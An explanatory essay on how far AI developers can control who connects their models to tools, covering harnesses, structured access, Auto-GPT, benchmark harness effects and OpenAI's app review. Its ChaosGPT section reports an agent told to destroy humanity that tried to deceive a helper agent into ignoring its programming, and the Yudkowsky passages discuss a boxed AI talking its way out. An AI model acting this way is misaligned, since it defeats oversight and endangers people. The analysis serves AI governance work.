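# Whether an AI developer can stop others from giving its model tools, or from letting it build more

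## How a text-producing model comes to act, and where its developer can intervene

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot send an email, move money or delete a file. It can do these things when somebody writes software that reads the model's text and carries out the instructions in it. The companies that train the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, write some of that software. Their customers write much more of it, and so do people who have no dealings with the companies.

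This division of labour makes control difficult. A developer may judge its model safe enough to answer questions but not to run commands on a computer, or safe for a hospital to use but not for an anonymous buyer. Whether it can enforce such limits depends on where the model runs, who writes the software around it, and how much of that software the developer can observe.

### From prompt to action

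A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A developer that wants to keep the weights to itself runs the model on its own computers, or on a cloud company's, and offers customers an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for their programs to send requests and get replies.

Suppose a dental clinic has built an assistant on Claude, Anthropic's model, and a patient asks it to move an appointment to Thursday. Anthropic's technical documentation page *How tool use works* describes the steps that follow. The clinic's program sends the patient's message to the API with a list of tools, which are programs the model can call by producing text in an agreed form. The list gives each tool's name and the inputs it expects. A tool for changing appointments, for example, might need a patient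 number and a date. The model replies with a short structured text that names this tool and fills in the number and date. The calendar doesn't change until the clinic's program reads this reply and runs its own code to change it. The program then sends a second request containing the whole conversation so far and the result. The model may call another tool, perhaps one that emails a confirmation, or write its final answer. The cycle continues as long as the replies contain calls to the clinic's tools.

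According to the documentation, the model "never runs anything on its own". Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, including web search and code execution. For a few other common operations, such as running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), editing files and controlling a desktop or a browser, Anthropic publishes a standard format that it has trained Claude to use, and the customer's program carries out the operation. Customers define the remaining tools themselves, and these account for the vast majority of the traffic. Claude receives only the description of such a tool and the result it returns, not its code, so if the clinic's appointment tool also copied patient records to an advertiser, the exchange might not show it.

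The software that runs this cycle is the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and notes that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating a harness and a model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop that handles the calls. The distinction matters little to the question of control, since a customer can write both.

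Besides passing messages along, a harness can improve a model's results. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, describes an early demonstration with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a harness that let the model work in repeated rounds raised its score from 48.1% to 95.1%, above the newer GPT-4 answering in one go. Short programming problems are a favourable case, because a program can run the code and report the errors. Even so, a developer that has tested its model only in its own harness does not know what the model can do in someone else's. Liu concludes that risks arising between a model's output and an outside action are hard to manage through controls on the model alone.

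A harness doesn't need the official tool format either. Anthropic recommends tool calls as better engineering than writing pattern-matching code to extract a decision from the model's ordinary prose, which implies that pattern matching is also possible. If a developer switched tool calling off, its model would still produce text that a program could read and act on. Outsiders connected GPT-4 to tools in roughly this way in 2023, with a program named Auto-GPT. Once one of the tools is a shell, the agent can write and run further programs (self-extension), so the list of tools in the first request no longer shows much of what the system can do.

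### The box, and why people open it

Long before any of this software existed, some people proposed keeping a powerful AI in a box, meaning sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against the proposal in 2002, saying that a mind much cleverer than a human could talk its keeper into letting it out. He tried this in March and July of that year in two private online chats of at least two hours each. He played the AI against a volunteer gatekeeper, who would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not letting it out. Both sides kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are weak evidence about real machines and trained guards, because a human played the AI and the gatekeepers were volunteers.

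One of the rules Yudkowsky wrote afterwards is more relevant to tools than the outcomes are. A gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint from the AI, or allows it limited internet access, has not lost the game, although Yudkowsky grants that a real AI could obviously use either one to escape. The game was about persuasion, so it did not cover a gatekeeper who gives the AI some access because that makes it more useful.

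*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a later essay that Yudkowsky co-wrote, centres on that keeper. It argues that an AI under a dozen metres of concrete is "safe, but useless". Its builders want new medicines and machines from it, and any channel that lets those out also lets the AI influence the outside world. If only one person, Alice, may talk to the system, and she builds what it designs without fully understanding the design, then the AI is acting through her. The rest of the essay observes that AI companies let their models run code, software firms sell assistants that read their users' email, and smaller actors connect each new model to every tool they can find. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that systems that act will outperform systems that only advise (the "tool AIs" of the title), both economically and in intelligence, so a world that uses only advisers is unstable.

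This argument gives reason to expect that demand for connections will persist, and that a developer who wants to withhold them will have to keep turning away customers with good reasons to ask. It doesn't show that every system will end up connected to everything, because limited connections can be useful too. The clinic gets most of what it wants from an assistant that can only change appointments, and a harness can hold every payment until a person approves it. The box had one owner and one gatekeeper, but a model sold through an API can have thousands of customers, each of whom can attach tools to its text.

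### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) supplied a theory for this commercial arrangement. It treats a model as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Structured access means doing this with two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. They can be part of the software, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, or procedural, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own version of it.

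Shevlane uses the chatbot DialoGPT to argue against sharing only part of the information. Microsoft researchers worried about the chatbot's offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. The release was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model for everything. He argues that no level of know-how enables only the good applications. Published information also spreads from person to person, and nobody can recall it. He therefore prefers models that stay in the cloud, where the developer can monitor traffic, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. A developer can try to protect a copy on the user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights, but he calls this an "uphill struggle".

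One objection is that this concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open publication lets people use a system but gives them no say over how others use it. This answer works only where such bodies exist and have real authority over the developer.

A further limit applies to tools such as the clinic's calendar, which is outside the developer's interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses Shevlane's proposal alongside Solaiman's scale of release options, which runs from fully closed systems through API access to downloadable weights, and observes that both concern a developer's decisions about its own interface.

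### The developer's points of control

A developer that wants to decide who connects its model to what can intervene at seven points, listed below roughly in the order a customer meets them.

1. It can hold the weights. While they stay on its servers, every request passes through its hands, and its security staff may notice an attempt to copy them. After a publication or an undetected theft it sees nothing: neither who runs the model nor with which tools. It also cannot be sure whether a customer is saving replies in order to train another model on them (distillation), though Shevlane notes that quotas on requests make this harder.

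2. It can choose its customers. It sees what applicants submit about their identity and purpose. It does not see whether this is true, whether it will still be true next year, or who the end users of a customer's product are.

3. It can write contract terms. A ban on certain connections gives the developer grounds to act but reveals no breach. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), which Meta's licence prohibited, as proof that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public. The case is an allegation, and it concerns downloadable weights. On a hosted model the developer can back the same clause by closing the account.

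4. It can decide which tools to supply itself. When Anthropic runs a web search or executes code for a customer, it can observe the operation and its result, and it can restrict or withdraw the tool. It gets no such view of an equivalent tool on the customer's own machine, and withdrawing its own does not disable that one.

5. It can train the model to refuse. On a hosted model it can count the refusals. But a refusal depends on the text in the conversation, and the text may describe a tool wrongly. Even with a tool's code in hand, no general method can determine in advance what every possible program will do. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model until the refusals disappear.

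6. It can monitor. The API carries prompts, tool descriptions, calls and the results that customers return, so a developer that examines them can notice when a narrow application turns into a broad one. What a tool really did, and what became of a reply after it left the API, remain out of view.

7. It can cut off access. This stops the next request from the account and undoes nothing that has already happened. The developer may not recognise the same person behind a new account, or behind a model-access intermediary, a service that passes its own users' requests on to the model. The harness survives as well. Liu finds that current designs are converging on "provider abstraction", which lets an operator substitute one company's model for another's.

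### Three standards of reliability

"Reliable" can mean different things here, and a control may be reliable in one sense but not another. An unauthorised connection between a model and a tool is one the developer does not allow. Most connections are authorised, since developers like Anthropic invite their API customers to bring their own tools.

The permanent standard requires that nobody ever connects the system without permission. A single unauthorized connection violates it, and because one could always happen later, the developer can never confirm that it has been met. The time-limited standard requires that nobody does so for a stated period, such as the six months after release in which other companies repair the software flaws that the model can find. This standard can be met, but the developer can know that it was met only if it would have noticed a breach. The cost standard requires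 that connecting the system without permission be too expensive to be worthwhile for a stated kind of actor. A claim to meet it must name the actor and the budget, because a control that stops a hobbyist with $500 may not slow an intelligence service at all.

An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows how the number of customers wears down the permanent standard. Let a developer have 10,000 customers, each with a 0.01% chance of passing its access on to an outsider. Each one keeps to the rules with probability 0.9999. If they act independently, the probability that all of them do is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, and the probability that at least one does not is

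1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

To reduce the chance of at least one leak to 1%, the developer would need each customer's chance of leaking to be about one in a million. If the 0.01% chance per customer is a yearly rate, the chance of at least one leak within five years exceeds 99%.

Assuming that customers act independently ignores influences that can affect many of them at once, such as a price rise, instructions on a forum or a broker who controls hundreds of accounts. In the extreme case, either all 10,000 customers pass on their access or none does. The chance of any leak then falls to 0.01%, but a leak involves every account. The expected number of leaking customers is still one, as it is under independence. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how often control fails and badly understate how large a failure can be.

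The calculation also assumes that every customer is equally likely to cause a leak. If one applicant fully intends to resell and the other 9,999 never would, the average is still 0.01%, but a leak is certain. The 63% figure also has no bearing on the cost standard, because an outsider still has to find the customer who is willing to sell and pay the price.

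## Auto-GPT, 2023: outsiders connect GPT-4 to tools

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT use other companies' software. It planned to expand access slowly, starting with a small group of users. One week later, a programmer outside the company published Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's API customers give its models similar abilities immediately.

### Plugins and the ordinary API

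OpenAI called the new connections plugins. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explains that a company made a plugin by putting its own API online and writing a short file that described what the API did and how to call it. When a user switched the plugin on, OpenAI's software placed the description in the model's prompt. Twelve companies supplied the first plugins, including the travel agency Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and Zapier, which connects web services to one another.

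OpenAI first gave plugin access to a small number of developers and paying subscribers. API customers who wanted plugins in their own products had to wait until after a trial period. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because testers looking for dangers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information passed to them. It also limited the two plugins it ran itself. Its browser could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran the model's programs in a sealed environment with no internet connection.

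Customers who wrote their own software had no such limits. OpenAI knew about this work, since the announcement mentions that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023), a Fortune article, describes the two programs that made the idea popular. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of an Edinburgh software company, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March. The user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to divide the goal into tasks and choose the next action, which the program then carried out.

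BabyAGI came from Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who wondered whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself. His first version only planned and did not act on its answers. By mid-April several other developers had published versions that acted on the internet, including a team from LangChain, an open-source project for linking prompts together. Nakajima told Kahn that he was mainly an investor, not a software developer, and new to the site where he had posted his code, so starting a project like this took only modest skill. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were both free, but OpenAI charged the user for every request. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large bill.

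OpenAI sold API access so that people would write software with it, and had recently stopped requiring customers to register their applications, so none of this was a breach. The episode is a test of whether a developer could, if it wanted to, sell a model's text through an API and still keep tool use inside an official programme.

### ChaosGPT

In a video posted on 5 April, someone gave Auto-GPT deliberately harmful goals. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* says the system was a modified Auto-GPT running GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, through OpenAI's official API. It could browse the web, read and save files, exchange messages with other GPT agents and execute code. Its instructions described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" with five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate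 people and become immortal.

Auto-GPT normally waited for its user to approve each action, but the user who ran ChaosGPT chose a continuous mode instead. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* describes the warning that appeared, to which the user typed "y", that the program might run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) recounts what ChaosGPT did. The model first planned to find the most destructive weapons available, and the program ran a Google search that returned a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. The model then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. ChaosGPT also started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research, but this agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT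 drafted messages meant to deceive it into ignoring its programming. When these failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching. Its only effect on the world by the time Vice published the article was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

This shows little about how dangerous such a program might become, because the 2023 models were bad at long tasks and this program had few useful resources. It shows more about who controlled what. OpenAI's safety training had an effect once, when the helper agent refused. But if The Decoder is right about the model, GPT-3.5 refused under one prompt and planned the end of humanity under another. The approval step was part of the harness, so the user could remove it with one keystroke.

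### Tool use without a tool feature

If the dental clinic from the previous section had built its assistant in April 2023, when OpenAI had not yet opened plugins to API customers, it could still have given the model access to a calendar.

1. The clinic's program sends a prompt in plain English. It contains the patient's request to move an appointment to Thursday and a short explanation of three commands. To see the free times on a day, write FREE and the date. To move an appointment, write MOVE, the patient's number and the new time. To answer the patient, write REPLY and the answer. The prompt ends by asking for one command and nothing else.

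2. The model writes "FREE 13 April". At this point nothing has happened except that OpenAI's servers have returned three words.

3. The clinic's program reads the first word, finds it on its list and looks up 13 April in the calendar.

4. The program adds the command and its result, two free times at 9:30 and 14:00, to the end of the old prompt and sends everything back to the model.

5. The model writes "MOVE 4417 13 April 14:00". The program changes the calendar, adds a note that the change succeeded, and sends the prompt a third time. Now the model writes a REPLY, which the program forwards to the patient.

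Auto-GPT gave GPT-4 a longer list of commands, and a goal instead of a patient's message. It ran the same loop as official tool use, but OpenAI did not help define the commands, and its API carried them as ordinary text.

OpenAI could have tried to block the loop while still selling text by searching prompts for lists of commands. But customers who want an address split into street, town and postcode, or a row for a spreadsheet, also ask for output in a fixed form. A filter strict enough to stop the clinic would stop them too, unless it could judge from the prompt what the customer's program was going to do with the reply. The clinic could also replace its commands with any other words its own program recognised.

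An official feature does bring something, which is reliability. A developer can train its model to produce calls in one exact format, and a model without that training will more often leave out a date or add a polite sentence that the program can't interpret. Take invented figures. If the model writes a usable command 95% of the time and a task takes 20 commands, it gets through the whole task without a malformed one with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Now let the program notice a malformed command and ask once more. If the second attempt is as good as the first and independent of it, each step fails with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the task succeeds with probability

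0.9975^20 ≈ 95%.

A simple check in the customer's program therefore does much of what the official feature would have done, though it does not catch a well-formed command that names the wrong patient. Withholding the feature did not come close to stopping a hobbyist in 2023. It leaves outsiders with somewhat more errors and repeated requests, which could help meet only the cost standard among the three standards in the previous section.

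### Did plugins add risk beyond the API?

People argued about this within days of OpenAI's announcement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not like the plugins, but he wrote that if GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, users could already connect it to everything through the API with slightly more effort. They could put calls to GPT-4 into any program and any feedback loop.

One commenter objected that OpenAI had done something outsiders could not. The company described the model behind the plugins as an experimental one "that knows when and how to use plugins", which suggested extra training. An outsider could only describe a tool in the prompt and hope that the model understood it. The commenter's account of how the training worked was a guess, and another reader challenged it, but Zvi accepted the main point and revised his post. Auto-GPT appeared soon afterwards and ran on the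 ordinary API, which suggests that the extra training was useful but not necessary.

Another reply was that an official button would lead far more people to connect the model to their email and files and come to depend on the result, because the button suggests that experts have already checked the connection. People who have to build the connection themselves probably have the skill to ask whether it is wise, and may take precautions.

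The two sides were judging different risks. If the worry is that one determined person connects the model to something dangerous, plugins changed very little, as Zvi argued. If the worry is the total damage from careless use, plugins matter a great deal, because an official feature in a popular product can multiply the number of users. Auto-GPT weakened the second argument somewhat, because once Richards had done the work, other people could skip it. They still had to install a program and pay for API access, which most ChatGPT users would never do. They also gave up protections that OpenAI had built into its plugins, such as a browser that couldn't submit forms. A developer that withholds an official feature therefore keeps the casual majority away from tools, but more determined users have to rely on whatever safeguards outside programmers have written.

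### The compute-equivalent gain

A developer might tolerate outside harnesses if they added little to what its model could do. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much they add. It studied "post-training enhancements", meaning anything that improves a finished model's performance, including tools, better prompts and agent programs such as Auto-GPT. Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a reading test, so the paper expressed each improvement as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced it.

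The calculation has four steps. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of computing C, and measure its performance p. Measure its performance p\* with the enhancement. Estimate C′, the computing needed to train a model that reaches p\* without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is then

CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose a model trained with 100 units of compute answers 40% of questions correctly by itself and 55% with a search engine. If a model would need 500 units of training compute to reach 55% by itself, the search engine has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

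Most of the enhancements surveyed had gains above 5 on the benchmarks they were tested on, and some had gains above 20. Toolformer, a typical case, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was at least 20. Measured the same way, its gain on a different set of questions was only about 7. The extra training took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

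Davidson and colleagues took scores from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and could often estimate only a lower bound. They had little confidence in any individual estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group. A gain of 20 from a calculator means that the model does arithmetic as well as one trained with 20 times the computing. The model with more training would still be better overall, because training helps with nearly everything.

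Toolformer needed additional training, which outsiders can do only if they have the model's weights or the developer offers training as a service. An ordinary API customer is limited to the methods in the survey that need no training, but the gains from these were still large. Showing the model a few solved examples had a gain above 26 on one language benchmark and less elsewhere. Asking it to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. An agent program named LATS had a gain above 10 on HumanEval, the programming problems mentioned in the previous section, though it cost about 80 times as much to run.

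These figures are dated, because developers have since trained many of the same habits into their models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this trend internalization and traces it through planning, tool use and recovery from errors. A model that already reasons step by step gains less from being prompted to do so. Harnesses still matter, though, because newer ones do more. The paper lists six jobs for them: presenting observations, choosing what goes into the prompt, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work, and checking results.

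### Measurements from 2026

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured the effect of the harness, the software around a model, by running five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same tasks in three harnesses. One ran a plain loop of reasoning and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a full plan before using any tools. The tasks were 139 questions from the two easier levels of GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and harness, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

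The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56% correctly in the plain loop and 84% with planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and counting those runs as wrong answers cuts the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was only 6 points. Starace had predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the comparison, gained the most on the harder questions.

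The plain loop also had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a web search tool, and it had no text editor, so the 28 points can't be credited to the structure of the loop alone. The two harnesses with identical tools gave Opus similar advantages over the plain loop. This confound is a serious problem for comparing the loops, but it matters much less for the question of control, because an outsider who writes a harness also chooses its tools.

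Bigger gaps appear on public leaderboards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from software engineering tests. On one test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The six leading models were all within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness. On another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. These comparisons are uncontrolled, since different teams built the harnesses with different budgets, and a low score may only mean that a harness suited the test badly.

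Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, with three models and three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each. The strongest harness could retry after an error, check work and compress a long history, while the weakest could do none of these.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
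| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within the same harness made a difference of 2.5 to 5 points. The design favours this result, because the researchers picked models already close together on a leaderboard and harnesses far apart in features. The ranking of the models also changes from column to column, but some of those changes depend on half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The gain from the full harness is more convincing because it appears in all three models.

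A smaller study, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), found much less difference between harnesses. It ran two models in three widely used open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates in different harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. One task was worth 2 points, and the 95% interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Vats and Golev also tested only finished products and gave them nearly the same instructions, whereas Zhang and colleagues had included a deliberately bare harness. Together, the two results suggest that an outsider gains a lot by moving from a crude harness to a competent one and may gain little by choosing among competent ones, which are free to download.

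The cost per solved task did change greatly with the harness. Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens (the short pieces of text by which companies bill) per solved task in Goose and about 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many, though part of the gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, $500 would buy about 17,800 solved tasks in Goose and about 440 in OpenCode. A developer that claims its prices are too high for a hobbyist therefore has to say which harness it assumed.

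The most extreme measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but an outside organisation soon got a similar effect with the next model.

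ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores from two harnesses run by the foundation behind the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for keeping hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The model was set to reason for different amounts in those two results, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same reasoning setting.

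| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The same article admits that the press, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. ARC-AGI-3 probably exaggerates how much harnesses matter in general, because forgetting what it has worked out about a game puts a player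 at an unusual disadvantage.

In this case the developer's own features gave the better result, and OpenAI recommends the same settings to its API customers. These features also give OpenAI some leverage, because it keeps the hidden reasoning. It could refuse to preserve that reasoning for a customer it distrusts, which would make the customer's agent much worse on tasks like these. The agent would still work, and the customer could try to compensate with a better memory or more tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in an outside harness that let it run code, where Astra wrote its own programs for solving each game.

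### What a test in one harness can establish

A developer that tests its model before release usually wants to know whether the model can do something dangerous. If the model fails in one harness, the developer has learned only that this combination of model and harness fails. Starace notes that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

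Suppose a developer has decided to restrict any model that completes 70% of a set of hazardous tasks, and measures 56% for a new model. If an outside harness then added 28 points, as much as the best one added to Opus 4.7 on GAIA, the model would complete 84%, and the developer would have released a model it had meant to restrict. The effect on hazardous tasks could be larger or smaller, because GAIA consists of harmless office work and research questions. There is also some evidence that harnesses affect how safely a model behaves less than how much it can do. Starace cites a study by Gringras, with six models and 62,808 observations on safety benchmarks, that found only small effects once the question format was held constant.

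Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers apply protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one believed to be dangerous. It is hard to choose a single width for the buffer because, in the 2026 results, the difference in scores between harnesses ranged from nothing to 80 points, depending on the model, the tasks and, above all, how poor the weaker harness was. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by testing in its best harness, in several of the popular free ones, and with the sort of tools its customers are likely to connect. This testing costs far less than training a model, and Starace argues that even one alternative harness is enough to show whether a score is fragile.

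Testing before release can't cover a harness that somebody writes six months later. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can repeat the tests when a notable new harness appears and tighten access if the results are worse than expected. OpenAI could have done this with Auto-GPT, which was public, easy to download and ran through OpenAI's own API. If a harness is private, the developer would have to infer its existence from traffic to the model.

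## OpenAI's approval of applications, 2021 to 2026

Until November 2022, OpenAI required customers to describe what they had built, so it did not have to infer this from traffic. It dropped the requirement less than five months before Auto-GPT appeared. Four years later, it brought back prior approval, but only for model-access intermediaries.

### From review to monitoring

The first entry in the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from February 2021, confirmed that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements. By November 2021 its guidelines included uses it would almost always approve and uses it did not allow.

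Customers needed approval once their application was "live". *Going live*, from the programming-guide publisher Packt, defines this as serving the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues. A customer who went live without approval could lose their API key (the secret code that identifies an account) without warning, and perhaps be shut out permanently. According to Packt's *Going Live with OpenAI-Powered Apps*, the review was meant to help prevent deliberate and accidental misuse, and to help OpenAI and the customer plan for the computing power the application would need.

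OpenAI promised on its request form for pre-launch review to reply within about two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. It reorganised the rules as "App Review" in March 2022, and in June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements. From 25 October 2022, customers no longer had to wait for an answer. An OpenAI registration form asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes, and customers could launch as soon as they had submitted it, as long as they followed the policies and their application sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user. One developer called this "a sort of self-assessment" in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. On 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring registration too, and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

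The changelog gives no reasons for these changes, but delay may have been one. In another forum thread, *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, a developer had waited close to two months when someone replied that OpenAI had abolished the review the month before. This is only one complaint and may not be typical. In March 2023, TechPlugged's *OpenAI will allow developers to include ChatGPT into their applications* reported that OpenAI justified a mostly automated system by saying that the overwhelming majority of applications had passed the review.

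A high approval rate is weak evidence that a review does nothing. If 100 of 10,000 applicants intend some misuse, and reviewers catch half of them and refuse nobody else, they approve 99.5% of applications but still halve the number of bad ones that get through. The review may also deter other people from applying. But a growing company would want to stop, because in this example it carries out 200 reviews for every bad application it catches, which takes 100 hours at half an hour per review.

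The old rules would probably not have stopped Auto-GPT. Its users ran it on their own computers with their own API keys, so each copy served one person, well under the limit of five. OpenAI had designed its review for businesses that offered a product to the public, but people could get the product as free software without such a business.

### What a reviewer can check

If the dental clinic had applied for approval in 2021, a reviewer could have read its stated purpose, looked up the business, watched the assistant move an appointment, and asked what would happen if a patient mentioned chest pain. Such a review would have caught openly stated forbidden purposes and some careless designs. But the demonstration, like the API traffic, would not have shown what the appointment tool did inside the clinic's computers.

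After approval, the clinic could change nearly everything the reviewer had looked at without needing a new API key. It could connect a second tool that orders prescriptions, rewrite the instructions at the start of every prompt, or license the assistant to forty other clinics or to a company that sells diet pills. OpenAI might notice the new instructions and tool descriptions while monitoring traffic, but the review would have contributed only a record to compare them with.

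Even a modest rate of change makes an approval out of date quickly. If 5% of approved applications change each month in a way that would have mattered to the reviewer, the share that still match what the reviewer saw after a year is

0.95^12 ≈ 54%.

Review at launch therefore can't meet the permanent standard, and it could meet the time-limited standard only briefly, with monitoring to confirm that it did.

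OpenAI has since used approval that can lapse. Its Daybreak programme gives approved users less restricted help with cybersecurity. According to the programme's troubleshooting page, a person can lose this approval by switching off an account-security setting or by having no qualifying hardware key, a small physical device for logging in. Turning the setting back on doesn't automatically restore access. Software can check these conditions every day, which a reviewer couldn't do with a screen recording. These checks help show that the approved person is still the one using the account, but they don't show what that person has connected to the model.

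For other connections, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) now allow it to review, refuse or remove the outside applications that people connect to ChatGPT, but do not require it to do so. For OpenAI's own agent features, users decide how much access and authority to grant and are responsible for what the agent does. This allows OpenAI to hold someone responsible after an accident, but does not limit which connections people make.

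### The rule on intermediaries

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI announced that, from 20 November, services that let third parties "directly access" its models must first get its approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives two examples, model routers and AI gateways. A router sends each request to one of several companies' models, and a gateway gives customers a single entry point to them. An application does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features. Approved providers must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, and keep their enforcement in line with that of other services. OpenAI says it wants people to have the same safeguards whichever service they use to reach its models.

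It makes sense for OpenAI to scrutinize intermediaries because they hide their customers. If a gateway has 50,000 users and one of them asks for help with a break-in, OpenAI may see only a request from the gateway's account. It can close that account, which also cuts off the other 49,999 users, or it can ask the gateway to find the person. A gateway approved in advance has already agreed to find such users.

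The rule doesn't cover the clinic, because its patients can only use the features it has built, but it does cover a router, because its customers write their own prompts, bring their own tools and receive the model's replies directly. Many products are harder to classify. For example, a programming editor may use the model to power its own features, but also let users choose the model, write long instructions, connect outside tools and have an agent run shell commands. These users can do much of what a router's customers can. OpenAI's policy does not define direct access, so the company will have to decide such cases itself.

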